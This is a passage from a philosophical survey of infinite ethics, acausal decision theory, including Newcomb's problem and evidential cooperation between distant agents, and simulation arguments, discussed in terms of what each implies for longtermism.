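Bostrom also objects that a ranking shows only which world is better, not by how much, so we can't combine it with probabilities. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius responds by working out the expected welfare at each place before growing the bubble. That helps only if the possible worlds share the same places, and there may be no sensible way to match up locations in two universes of quite different shapes. The method then can't even rank a 99 per cent chance of a happy universe above a 99 per cent chance of a miserable one, if the remaining 1 per cent is a universe of another shape.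 Even so, Carlsmith says this family of views is probably his favourite, and Wilkinson has defended a version of it.

#### Finer infinite numbers

Ordinary infinity is a blunt instrument, because doubling it makes no difference. The hyperreal numbers, which mathematicians developed in the twentieth century, come in many infinite sizes. Bostrom tried them on this problem, and Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, has now developed the idea into a general way of adding up endless sums. He treats such a sum as its sequence of running totals:

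- 1 + 1 + 1 + … gives 1, 2, 3, … Call this number ω.
- 2 + 2 + 2 + … gives 2, 4, 6, …, which is exactly 2ω.
- One extra unit of welfare at the start of the first sum gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is ω + 1.

Finite acts therefore make a difference again. B contains about ω/2 good lives and A about ω/4, and the lizard's eternity is worth less than heaven. Ord thinks it was premature for economists and philosophers to cap value or discount the future just to avoid infinite totals. However, even a tiny probability of ω has infinite expected value, so infinite fanaticism remains.

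Problems arise when the running totals swing back and forth. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, which are positive at every odd position and negative at every even one. To say whether the sum is positive, we have to decide which infinite sets of positions count as "nearly all" positions. A complete set of such decisions is called an ultrafilter. If the odd positions count, the sum is about ω/2, and if the even ones do, it is −ω/2. Nobody can write down a whole ultrafilter, and there seems to be no moral reason to choose one over another. Ord responds that it is indeterminate whether this sum is above zero. He can still say that adding 7 to one term makes the total exactly 7 larger, because that is true on every ultrafilter.

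The totals also depend on the order in which we list people, and people, unlike moments in time, have no natural order. If we listed B's inhabitants so that only every fourth person had a good life, B would contain about ω/4 good lives instead of ω/2.

#### Leaving gaps

Another option is to accept that, for many pairs of infinite worlds, neither is better and they aren't equally good. Askell and Wilkinson have each argued that anyone who keeps Pareto for people must accept many such pairs. The islands help show why. Suppose Balmy is at least as good as Blustery whenever the two worlds contain entirely different people. By Pareto, the table's Blustery world is better than the Balmy world with the same people. That Balmy world is at least as good as a second Blustery world, which contains entirely different people. So the table's Blustery world must be better than the second one. But by the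 same argument, the second is better than the table's, which is a contradiction. If we suppose instead that Blustery is at least as good as Balmy, we get a similar contradiction by making group Y happy in Balmy and sad in Blustery. So when the two worlds contain entirely different people, neither can be at least as good as the other.

Gaps like these leave a person as open to exploitation as non-transitive preferences do. She pays a dollar to turn world A into world B, because B is better. She can't compare either world with a similar one full of strangers, so she has no reason to refuse a swap from B to that world, or from that world back to A. She is then back in A without her dollar. She could avoid this by refusing the last trade because of what she has already given up, but Carlsmith finds any such fix arbitrary.

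Gaps in the ranking may be unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that any ranking that satisfies even a weak version of Pareto, and treats worlds as equally good when finitely many people trade places, either leaves some worlds unranked or is impossible to write down explicitly. All these repairs are also for the smallest kind of infinity, where one could in principle number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians recognise endlessly many larger ones, and Carlsmith expects those to break whatever principles survive the smallest.

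### Is our reach finite?

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that we can leave all this aside when we make decisions, because everything we can affect is finite. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light years away. Eventually matter will decay and nothing capable of valuing anything will be left. Physics also limits how much information a region can hold, to about 10^122 bits for everything within reach. We can therefore choose between only finitely many states of the world, and the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

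They apply this even to people who say that some things are infinitely valuable. Suppose you would not give up your life for any number of bananas. The Milky Way contains enough matter for about 2 × 10^43 of them. If you value your life at one banana more than that, you will never make the trade, even though the value you place on your life is finite.

Sandberg and Manheim give three replies to the objection that physics might be wrong. First, new theories have tended to tighten the limits on what is possible, as relativity did, so we shouldn't assume that the next one will remove them. Second, they doubt that the usual case for maximizing expected value applies, because only one set of physical laws is true, so there is no series of gambles to average out. Third, they argue that some probabilities are too small to use at all. A man who puts the chance of receiving $100 billion at one in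 10^100 would not believe the money had arrived whatever bank statements or newspaper reports he saw, so it would be odd for him to act on that chance.

This last argument doesn't go far enough, because the chance that physics is mistaken could be much larger than that. A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, put the chance that physics is wrong about these limits above 0.1 per cent. Ignoring the most extreme 0.001 per cent of results would not exclude a possibility that likely. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any probability of error makes the expected value infinite again.

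In the comments on *On infinite ethics*, Manheim complained to Carlsmith that people already spent too much effort on the subject and that it had little bearing on real decisions. Carlsmith agreed that our effects are probably finite, but argued that infinities still matter in practice because physics may be wrong and because our choices may be evidence about infinitely many others. He added that an ethical theory should cover even impossible cases, since we have firm views about some of them, such as that an infinite heaven is better than an infinite hell. Manheim replied that fascinating ideas attract attention whether or not they are plausible, so they need more in their favour than a nonzero probability. He also saw no reason to trust intuitions about cases so far from the ones that formed them.

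Manheim is right that intuitions about infinite lizards are weak evidence. But someone who proposes to maximize expected value across the whole future has already agreed to count remote possibilities, and can't drop the infinite ones just because they cause problems.

### Does longtermism survive?

Tarsney and Wilkinson examine the case for longtermism based on the total view and expected value. An infinite universe leaves this case unchanged as long as we can predictably affect only finitely many people, because we can ignore everyone else.

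They think this covers the most plausible way our acts might have infinite effects. On some versions of the standard cosmology, random fluctuations will keep assembling conscious brains forever, long after the last stars have died. What we do now may affect which brains appear, but no one can predict how. The probabilities are the same whatever we choose, so the brains don't affect how our options compare.

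Baby universes and infinite computers are different, because if humanity survives this century, our descendants are slightly more likely to use them to create infinitely many people. What you eat for breakfast probably has no predictable effect on those odds, but work to prevent extinction does. The hard problems therefore arise in the choices that longtermists care about most.

Some of these choices are still easy. Raising the chance of an infinite happy population from 50 to 51 per cent is clearly good, and on the total view it outweighs anything finite. Such a population would almost certainly live in the far future, so this strengthens the case for longtermism. But it also makes that case fanatical, which is a problem for anyone who accepted longtermism on the understanding that it didn't depend on tiny probabilities.

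Other choices have no clear answer. The future population might contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Or we might influence its values so that welfare is more likely to follow the pattern 3, 4, 3, 4 than 2, 6, 2, 6. The first pattern is more equal, but the second has a higher average, and each is better for infinitely many people. If worlds like these can't be compared, preventing extinction may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

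Tarsney and Wilkinson expect many people would rather give up the total view than accept that. The alternatives they list are discounting the future, caring mainly about those close to us, counting only people who will exist whatever we do, and ignoring small probabilities. Each of these weakens the case for longtermism. Tarsney and Wilkinson think all these alternatives have worse drawbacks than the total view. They hope someone will find a way to extend the total view without leaving gaps everywhere, but admit nobody has yet.

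Longtermists usually insist that it makes no moral difference where or when someone lives. Carlsmith also points out that anyone who ranks infinite worlds by expanding bubbles has given up this claim, at least for infinite cases. That makes it harder to treat the irrelevance of time and place as obvious, though it doesn't follow that people matter less if they live later.

### Why stop here?

People who already refuse to stake everything on tiny chances of huge finite prizes can refuse for the same reason when the prize is infinite. But they still have to address how to rank infinite worlds. Carlsmith says everyone faces this problem, because people who reject utilitarianism also think that a heaven with specks of dust is better than a hell with lollipops.

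Another reason to stop is that the argument no longer provides a way to decide what to do. Fanaticism about finite stakes gives clear, if unwelcome, guidance, but someone who is fanatical about infinite stakes has to choose between baby universes, distant copies of herself and several religions, with no agreed way to compare them. Carlsmith says he would be nervous about anyone who left a job in pandemic prevention to help humanity break out of a simulation, or became a Catholic because Catholicism seemed slightly more likely than other faiths. He would rather leave such questions to wiser successors.

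Bostrom mentions people who ask only that an ethical theory give sensible advice in realistic situations, whatever it implies about bizarre ones. Adding up all the value in the universe fails even that test, because the universe may really be infinite. Counting only the difference one makes seems to pass, provided that the difference is finite. Someone who takes this view can keep comparing bednets with AI safety much as before, as long as she counts only what her choices cause and not what they reveal about people she can never affect.

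## Can our choices matter where they have no causal effect?

If people far away tend to choose as a donor does, perhaps she should choose as though she were deciding for them too. Her decision might then matter mainly because of strangers who will never hear of her. The argument for this adds up to three premises:

- Causal decision theory, the rule of choosing by what one's act would cause, is wrong, or at least might be.
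- Many agents elsewhere decide in ways correlated with our own, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
- We can make a reasonable guess at what those agents value.

The premise about values matters only to someone who wants to cooperate with distant agents. The universe has to be very large but not necessarily infinite.

### Two identical agents

Joe Carlsmith's main argument against causal decision theory is a case he described to Wiblin and colleagues. You are a deterministic AI system, so the same inputs always lead you to the same choice. You want money for yourself and don't care about anyone else, including copies of you. Somebody makes a perfect copy, moves it light years away and gives you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. These are your payoffs:

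| | Your twin sends | Your twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The causal argument is that you should keep the thousand. Nothing you do can reach your twin in time to affect him, so you should treat his choice as fixed. Whatever he chooses, keeping the thousand leaves you $1,000 richer.

According to the evidential argument, you can't end up in two of the four boxes, because your twin runs the same program on the same inputs and will do whatever you do. If you write a message on your whiteboard, the same message will appear on his. So you will get either a million dollars or a thousand, and you should prefer the million.

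The two theories use different probabilities. A causal theorist holds fixed the probability of everything her act can't affect. An evidential theorist uses the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. Suppose you start out 99 per cent sure that your twin will keep the money:

- Causal value of sending: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Causal value of keeping: $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
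- Evidential value of sending: $1,000,000
- Evidential value of keeping: $1,000

Carlsmith complains that nobody who understood the case would expect $10,000 after sending. Causal theorists reply that their opponents are doing what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a good sign rather than for what it would achieve.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* doubted that the set-up favours either side. Suppose both twins keep the money. It seems true that if you had sent yours, your twin would have sent his. But your program was always going to keep the money given those inputs, so "if you had sent yours" describes something impossible. Anything follows from an impossibility, including that your twin would still have kept his. The logical point is fair, but it applies to every choice in a deterministic world,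 and we still have to make choices.

A causal theorist who knows on Monday that someone will copy her on Tuesday has good reason to commit to sending, because on Monday she can still cause what both versions will do. But the dispute remains for civilisations that already exist elsewhere. They did not start as copies of us, so no commitment we make now can cause them to cooperate.

### Newcomb's problem

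The wider debate began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor who is almost never wrong put the $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if she expected you to take both.

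Causal theorists take both boxes, because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and a friend who could see inside would always tell you to take the extra thousand. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Carlsmith imagines practising with toy money. However hard you try to trick the predictor, the opaque box is full when you take it alone and empty when you take both, so you would know what to expect by the time you played for real money. Causal theorists accept that people who take one box end up richer, but say this is only because the predictor rewards irrational people.

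In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31 per cent favoured taking both boxes, 21 per cent favoured taking one, and 47 per cent gave some other answer. Most of that last group had no view. Of the 931 respondents, 219 said they didn't know the problem well enough and 124 were undecided, while only a few proposed an alternative. About 60 per cent of those who chose a side favoured taking both boxes, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to do so.

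Evidential theory has awkward cases too. Suppose a brain lesion both kills people and makes them smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Refusing to smoke seems pointless, even though it would be evidence that you don't have the lesion. Evidential theorists can reasonably reply that if the lesion works by making you want to smoke, you already have the bad evidence once you notice the desire, and smoking adds nothing to it.

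Carlsmith finds another case more damaging for evidential theory. A trustworthy predictor sends you a letter saying that either you have termites, which would cost you a million dollars, or you will pay her $1,000, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying is excellent evidence that your house is free of termites, so evidential theorists pay. But paying doesn't keep termites away, and people who would pay just get more of these letters. Carlsmith still leans weakly towards evidential theory over causal theory. Others prefer newer theories, such as functional decision theory, on which you should take one box but ignore the letter. The arguments about distant agents work with most of these theories too.

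### From a twin to a universe

Exact twins are rare, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that similar reasoning is enough. In a simplified version of his game, 20 people who reason similarly must each choose, without communicating, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. A lone taker would get $43, so the causal argument for taking is as strong as before. Hofstadter called giving "superrational". When he tried a similar game with his friends, 14 took and six gave, including one who decided by tossing a coin.

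Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies the idea to civilisations that will never meet:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of agents we can never contact, and some of them think about these problems much as we do.
2. Many of them have different values, because knowing how to pursue goals well doesn't tell anyone which goals to have.
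3. We can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to our own, and they can sometimes do the same for ours.
4. If we do, that is evidence that others who reason like us will too, so we should expect our own values to fare better across the universe as a whole.
5. Everyone in this position does best by pursuing the same weighted mixture of all the cooperators' values.

His example is a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it a bit more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to people elsewhere with other values. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of both art and misery, and could easily relieve the misery. If each does what the other would want, both get more of what they value, though neither will ever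 know it.

Oesterheld works out when this is worthwhile. Suppose all the agents choose in perfect unison. Each can produce *a* units of value by her own standards, or *b* units for each of *k* others picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect help from *k* others, so helping is better when

*k* × *b* > *a*

Even if each agent can help only one other, she should help whenever *b* is larger than *a*, so her own values get no priority.

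Weaker correlations raise the bar. For two agents, let *p* be the chance that the other helps if I help, and *q* the chance that he helps if I don't. Helping is then better when

*b* > *a*/(*p* − *q*)

If the chances are 80 and 20 per cent, the help has to be worth at least five-thirds of what the helper gives up. If they differ by only one percentage point, it has to be worth at least 100 times what the helper gives up.

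In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, Oesterheld explains that this kind of cooperation can give you reason to help a civilisation that could never help you, because your helping is evidence that others who could help you will. Nobody needs to check up on anyone else. Pretending to cooperate gains you nothing, because making a half-hearted effort is evidence that others are doing the same.

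His practical advice is fairly tame. He wants people to encourage moral reflection, respect for a variety of values, and cooperation between groups on Earth whose values conflict. He thinks the most important step may be making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason well about decisions, since they will be better than we are at working out what distant agents want. He doesn't think the argument matters much in everyday life, because people on Earth usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

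### Trade by prediction

People often call all of this acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who can't affect each other but can reason about each other's choices. Oesterheld reserves the term for cases where each agent has a detailed model of the other.

Imagine two superintelligences in regions that can never exchange a signal. One wants gardens and the other wants music. Each can work out how the other's program runs, and each adopts the rule "I will make some of what you want if and only if you make some of what I want." Each cooperates because it predicts that the other will cooperate only on that condition, much as in an ordinary bargain, so they don't have to think alike.

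The predictions can be circular. To predict the second agent, the first must know what the second predicts about the first, and so on. Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes avoid this problem and cooperate. Humans cannot read an alien mind in this way, so Oesterheld recommends that we rely on the correlation between agents who reason similarly instead of on a detailed model.

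Modelling also makes threats possible. An agent that can predict your response might commit to creating something you hate unless you serve its goals. The natural defence is a firm policy of never giving in, because threatening someone who will ignore the threat is pointless. But this deters only those who care whether their threats work. In another of Carlsmith's termite cases, a predictor who enjoys such games writes to everyone once a year and puts termites in the house of anyone she expects to refuse to pay her $1,000, so people who refuse on principle get termites every year. Cooperation by correlation carries less of this danger because it involves no conditions and no particular partner who could make demands.

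### The evidentialist's wager

*The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019) argues that an altruist usually can't ignore all this, even if she thinks causal decision theory is probably right. Its example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected you to take B alone, and nothing otherwise.

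On the causal theory, taking both boxes saves one extra life. On the evidential theory, taking B alone saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, so taking B alone is better by 8.8 lives. Now suppose you are 99 per cent sure of the causal theory, and weight what is at stake on each theory by how likely you think the theory is:

- For taking both: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- For taking B alone: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088

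So far you should take both boxes. But suppose other agents face similar choices, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. Each agent then adds 0.088 lives to the stakes on the evidential theory and nothing on the causal theory. With 1,025 such agents, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives, or 0.99 after weighting, which equals the weighted causal stakes. With more agents than that, you should take B alone.

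That is a small number compared with the 10^14 future lives in the lowest projection longtermists use. If one in a billion of those people faced a choice like this and were linked to you even this weakly, that would be 100,000 people. The result depends on altruism, because a selfish person doesn't care how many strangers get the cure.

The argument assumes that we should hedge between theories of rational choice. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which the opaque box holds either a million doses or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Hardly anyone thinks you should risk the million doses for the gum, even if causal theory is probably true. When they change the contents so that only the gum is at stake on the evidential theory but a million lives are at stake on the causal one, taking both boxes seems right.

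Hedging also requires a common scale for comparing the stakes. Finding one is notoriously hard for moral theories, since nobody knows how many units of a utilitarian's welfare equal one broken promise. MacAskill and colleagues think it is much easier for decision theories, because the causal and evidential theories can agree on how good every outcome is, such as saving a life, and differ only about which probabilities to use.

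"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that this scale is not biased by design, even though it lets the evidential theory count vast numbers of distant people and the causal theory count none. The paper gives a case where the evidential theory has less at stake. You can win money for a good charity, and your evil twin faces the same choice with half as much money for an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Because your twin will choose as you do, the evidential stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. But according to the paper, such cases are likely to be rare in a large universe, so in practice the evidential theory would nearly always win.

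They call it an open question whether we ought to hedge at all. If we should be uncertain about theories of choice, we should also be uncertain about whether to hedge between them, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. They claim only that if we should hedge, we should mostly follow the evidential theory.

The wager also starts to look like fanaticism as the number of agents grows. With 10^12 weakly linked agents, a credence of about one in 88 billion in evidential theory is enough for the wager to work, and in an infinite universe any credence above zero might be. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can reject the wager in these cases. But it is hard to justify a tiny credence in a view that a fifth of philosophers accept, and with a credence of 20 per cent the wager does not depend on a tiny probability.

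The wager's practical effect is less clear than its arithmetic suggests. Both theories may favour giving to a bednet charity, and the correlated donors only make giving more important. The theories disagree mainly in unusual cases, such as whether to promote the values of aliens.

### How much do we have in common with distant minds?

Nobody has measured the one percentage point in these examples. Carlsmith asks whether you should vote partly because your vote is evidence that other people will vote. But the more your decision depends on unusual theories of choice, the weaker the evidence it is about people who have never heard of them. It may be evidence only that a few others who take those theories seriously will vote.

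Oesterheld reports some evidence that ordinary people reason a little like this. In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, 97 per cent of people defected when they knew that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when they knew that he had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. We would expect this if people treated their own choice as a clue to the other player's, but the usual explanation is that they are inconsistent. Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind, and infers that the decisions of anyone who takes the argument seriously correlate little with the average person's.

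He relies instead on the number of agents. Even if 99.99 per cent of all agents have nothing in common with us, there may be a billion others who are each 1 per cent more likely to cooperate if we do, which makes 10 million extra cooperators in expectation. If these effects are real, a billion small and mostly independent ones add up to a nearly certain result, whereas a mugger's promise offers a tiny chance of a huge one.

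These correlations could also run the wrong way, if some agents tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks this unlikely, because learning that one agent cooperates should normally make us expect more cooperation from others. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and add that it would be a strange coincidence if such agents exactly balanced those who tend to choose as we do. If agents who do the opposite were more common, an altruist should take both boxes for their sake. This reply supports the claim that the stakes are high, but the advice could reverse if we have guessed the direction of the correlation wrongly. Someone who already feels clueless about the far future has little reason to feel more confident about how their choices correlate with those of agents in other galaxies.

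Another worry is that our choices may correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves. They would mostly share our values, so we would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different goals can make decisions in the same way. A group of sadists who each wanted more time to torture people would face the same puzzle about cooperation as anyone else.

Helping distant agents also requires knowing what they want, and small mistakes could ruin the attempt. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of boredom, and so replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Oesterheld answers that people often help one another without a full description of anyone's values, and that evolution gives some clues about what evolved creatures care about. Many value systems also agree about what to avoid, such as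 war and premature death. That seems enough to support his modest advice, but it would not justify giving up much that we value for strangers whose preferences we have inferred from our own.

### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom has developed a related idea that involves more deference. In a 2014 paper that Oesterheld quotes, he hoped that other civilisations would build AIs willing to cooperate, and suggested that our building such AIs might make it more likely that they would too. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, proposes that there may well be norms based on the "preferences or concordats of a cosmic host", which is roughly whatever advanced civilisations or other powers already exist. We might then have moral and self-interested reasons to build superintelligence that respects these norms. Bostrom thinks caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth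 could be objectionable, much as selfishness is in a person.

Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the host "might favor a short timeline" for superintelligence, because delay makes it more likely that nobody will ever build it. The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want, and about whether such different minds would come to think alike. This objection seems right, and it matters most for the suggestion about timing. We are uncertain how dangerous haste would be for people on Earth, but we have far more evidence about that than about what a host nobody has observed would want.

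### Who acts on it?

Most of the visible activity is research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work from 2017 to 2025 on Oesterheld's proposal, now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Some of it is about whether our choices resemble those of distant AIs and whether we could benefit their values. The centre published Oesterheld's original paper, but says the subject is not currently a research priority.

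Carlsmith believes acausal influence is real, at least between perfect twins, but he recommends against acting on this belief in ways that look stupid by ordinary standards. He strongly suspects any attempt to influence the wider universe with our present understanding will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it turns out to be right.

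## What if we are living in a simulation?

Some of the distant agents who think as we do may be programs running on someone's computer, and several philosophers think there is a fair chance that we are too. Their argument has three premises, none of them about right and wrong. The first is that minds can run on computers, which longtermists who count digital minds already accept. The second is that some civilisations run a great many simulations of people like us. The third is a rule about belief: if many observers have evidence like yours, you should reason as if you could be any of them.

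### Bostrom's three alternatives

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom considers "ancestor simulations", in which a technologically mature civilisation recreates the whole mental history of people at our stage of development. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could run one in a second using less than a millionth of its processing power, so a civilisation could run enormous numbers of them.

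Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, *q* the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

*pqN* / (*pqN* + 1)

Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations mature, 1 per cent of those run simulations, and each runs a million. Then *pqN* is 100, and about 99 per cent of people like us are simulated. For the share to fall below half, fewer than one civilisation in a million would have to mature and run simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

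1. Almost no civilisation at our stage reaches technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The third follows from the rule about belief if the other two are false. *Simulation expectation* (Thomas, 2021) compares this inference with ordinary reasoning about smokers. If one smoker in 15 develops lung cancer, and you know nothing relevant about yourself except that you smoke, your chance is one in 15.

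Bostrom does not claim that we live in a simulation. According to Thomas, the 2003 paper seems to imply that he puts the probability at about a third, and Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a figure of around 20 per cent from 2005. Bostrom has declined to give a number in later interviews.

The formula also has a gap. If civilisations that never run simulations had much larger early populations than those that do, most people could be real even if all three statements were false. Bostrom and Kulczycki published two repairs in 2011, but *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (Wehr, 2017) found errors in both. Wehr corrected the errors and judged the resulting arguments much less impressive than the original had seemed.

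A more basic worry is that what we know about computers comes from the world we see around us. If that world is a simulation, we know very little about the machines outside it or how many people live there, so it is hard to see how we could ever become confident that simulated people outnumber real ones.

### Versions that need less evidence

Joe Carlsmith points out another problem. Suppose our descendants will run many simulations of our century, but have lost all record of which books stood on your shelves. You might reason that no simulated person will see this exact row of titles, so you must be real. This feels like cheating. But if a world government had ruled that all future simulations must be of squid people, your human hands would seem like good evidence that you are real. Carlsmith thinks we should treat the two cases alike, and that neither the books nor the hands settle whether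 you are real.

The version of the argument preferred in *A stranger priority?* needs no assumptions about future computing power. Imagine that you have not been born and know only that the world will contain one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones. Someone shows you a photograph of a bookshelf and asks which of the ten centuries it will appear in. Nothing about the books favours any of them, so you give each the same probability. You are then born and one day see that bookshelf, but you still have no evidence about which of the ten centuries you are in. If you give 5 per cent to being the real owner of the books in such a world, you must give at least 45 per cent to being one of the nine simulated owners.

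If there are a million simulations of people like us, the chance that you are one of the real people is almost zero. You can still believe that simulated people like us are rare, or that you are one of them, but not that they are common and you are real.

Carlsmith worries that the reasoning behind his own version is hard to limit. Even if simulations seemed to require impossible amounts of computing power, everyone on Earth had sworn never to run one, and an asteroid were about to wipe us out, some advanced civilisation could still be running a trillion simulations of worlds that look exactly like this. Unless you think that is at least a trillion times less likely than things being as they seem, you should apparently conclude that you are simulated, and no evidence could change your mind. This resembles Pascal's mugging, with beliefs in place of money. You can avoid the conclusion by giving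 such crowded worlds a tiny probability from the start. The bookshelf argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares only worlds with the same number of people.

Thomas reaches a stronger conclusion. He asks what we should expect if we are real. In his toy example, there is then a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one. The possibilities have these relative weights:

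| Possibility | Weight |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and you are real | 9 |
| Many simulations, and you are real | 1 |
| Many simulations, and you are simulated | 100 |

The odds are 10 to 1 that you are simulated, even though simulations seemed unlikely at first. Thomas proves that the odds are always at least as high as the expected number of simulated people per real person, provided the rest of your evidence is irrelevant. A 1 per cent chance of a million simulated people per real person would make the odds at least 10,000 to 1.

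Carlsmith replies that Thomas accepts but then fails to apply the lesson that if there are many simulations, you are almost certainly in one. On that lesson, "many simulations, and you are real" shouldn't keep a ninth of the weight of "no simulations". You could instead give 90 per cent to a world without simulations and split the other 10 per cent 100 to 1 between being simulated and being real in a world with many simulations. That leaves a 9.9 per cent chance that you are simulated. Thomas's proof is still valid, but if you are real, the chance of many simulations is now only about one in 900.

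Thomas takes a different objection more seriously. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, whereas anyone simulating us would probably fake the distant parts to save computing power. If we do know that the universe is like this, that is evidence that we are not in a simulation. Thomas replies that the sky would look the same to simulated people, so if most people who see such a sky are simulated, seeing it may not be enough for us to know what the universe is like. He admits that he has no compelling argument for this reply.

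### What happens to the far future?

A simulation of the next billion years would cost far more than one of the next century, so most simulations of our period probably stop early. The people in them have no far future to improve. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, works out what this does to the case for longtermism. He compares the value of acts aimed at the far future, *L*, with the value of acts aimed at helping now, *S*:

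*L*/*S* = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

- *E*/*N* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the amount that an average spacefaring civilisation will create. It might be 10^-30.
- *F* is the share of that later experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets like ours, on the verge of settling space. Tomasik guesses 10^-6.
- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which could be more intense and easier to control. He guesses 10^4.
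- *D* is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. He guesses 10^-3.

Without simulations, *F* is zero and the far future outweighs the near term by 10^31 to 1. With the inputs in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, that ratio falls to 10^7 to 1. Making the future bigger barely changes the ratio, because a bigger civilisation also runs more simulations.

The idea behind the formula is that if you help someone today, all your simulated copies do the same, whereas work for the far future has an effect only when the few originals do it. A person who rejects this way of counting copies still gets the same ratio, because she should think that she is probably simulated and so probably has no far future to influence.

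The far future's advantage depends on *F*, which Tomasik says could be anywhere from almost 100 per cent to below 10^-15. If *F* is 10^-15, the advantage rises to 10^16. But he doesn't need to be sure that such simulations exist. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that *F* is around 10^-6, and it is otherwise negligible, the advantage is about 10^9, still far less than 10^31.

One objection is that we should act as though we are real, since that is when our choices matter most. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's comparison that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in an asylum. Tomasik replies that the stakes are also enormous if we are simulated, because a good deed then happens in a huge number of copies at once. Another objection is that some simulations may run for billions of years. He accepts this but notes that a civilisation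 can't simulate a future bigger than its computers allow, and he expects short simulations to be far more common, much as most computer programs today run only briefly.

On Tomasik's own figures, a longtermist should still put the far future first. But an advantage of ten million to one is much easier to overturn than one of 10^31 to one. Someone who thinks humanity has only a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming permanently safe should still put the far future first if the advantage is 10^31 to one, but could reasonably put the present first if it is ten million to one.

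### Ten boxes or ten billion

Our place in history might also be evidence about how long history will last. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra gives an example in which you wake up in a box. God tells you that he tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, he made ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, with one person in each. If it landed tails, he made ten billion. You step outside, see that your box is number 3, and try to work out how the coin landed.

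One of the two main rules for answering is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who actually exist. Waking up is not evidence about how many boxes there are, because there would have been people in boxes either way. But finding yourself in box 3 is strong evidence that there are ten boxes rather than ten billion, because the chance of being in that box is one in ten if there are ten and one in ten billion if there are ten billion.

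Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who might have existed. Waking up is then strong evidence for tails, because tails would have created a billion times as many people as heads. Seeing the 3 is equally strong evidence for heads, so the two cancel out.

| Rule | Odds on waking | Odds after seeing the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Even | A billion to one for ten boxes |
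| Self-indication | A billion to one for ten billion boxes | Even |

The doomsday argument applies the first rule to humanity. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity dies out soon, our place among all humans is unremarkable. If 1,000 trillion people will eventually live, only one in 10,000 of them comes as early as we do. Someone who started out thinking these two futures equally likely should now think early extinction is 10,000 times more likely than the long future.

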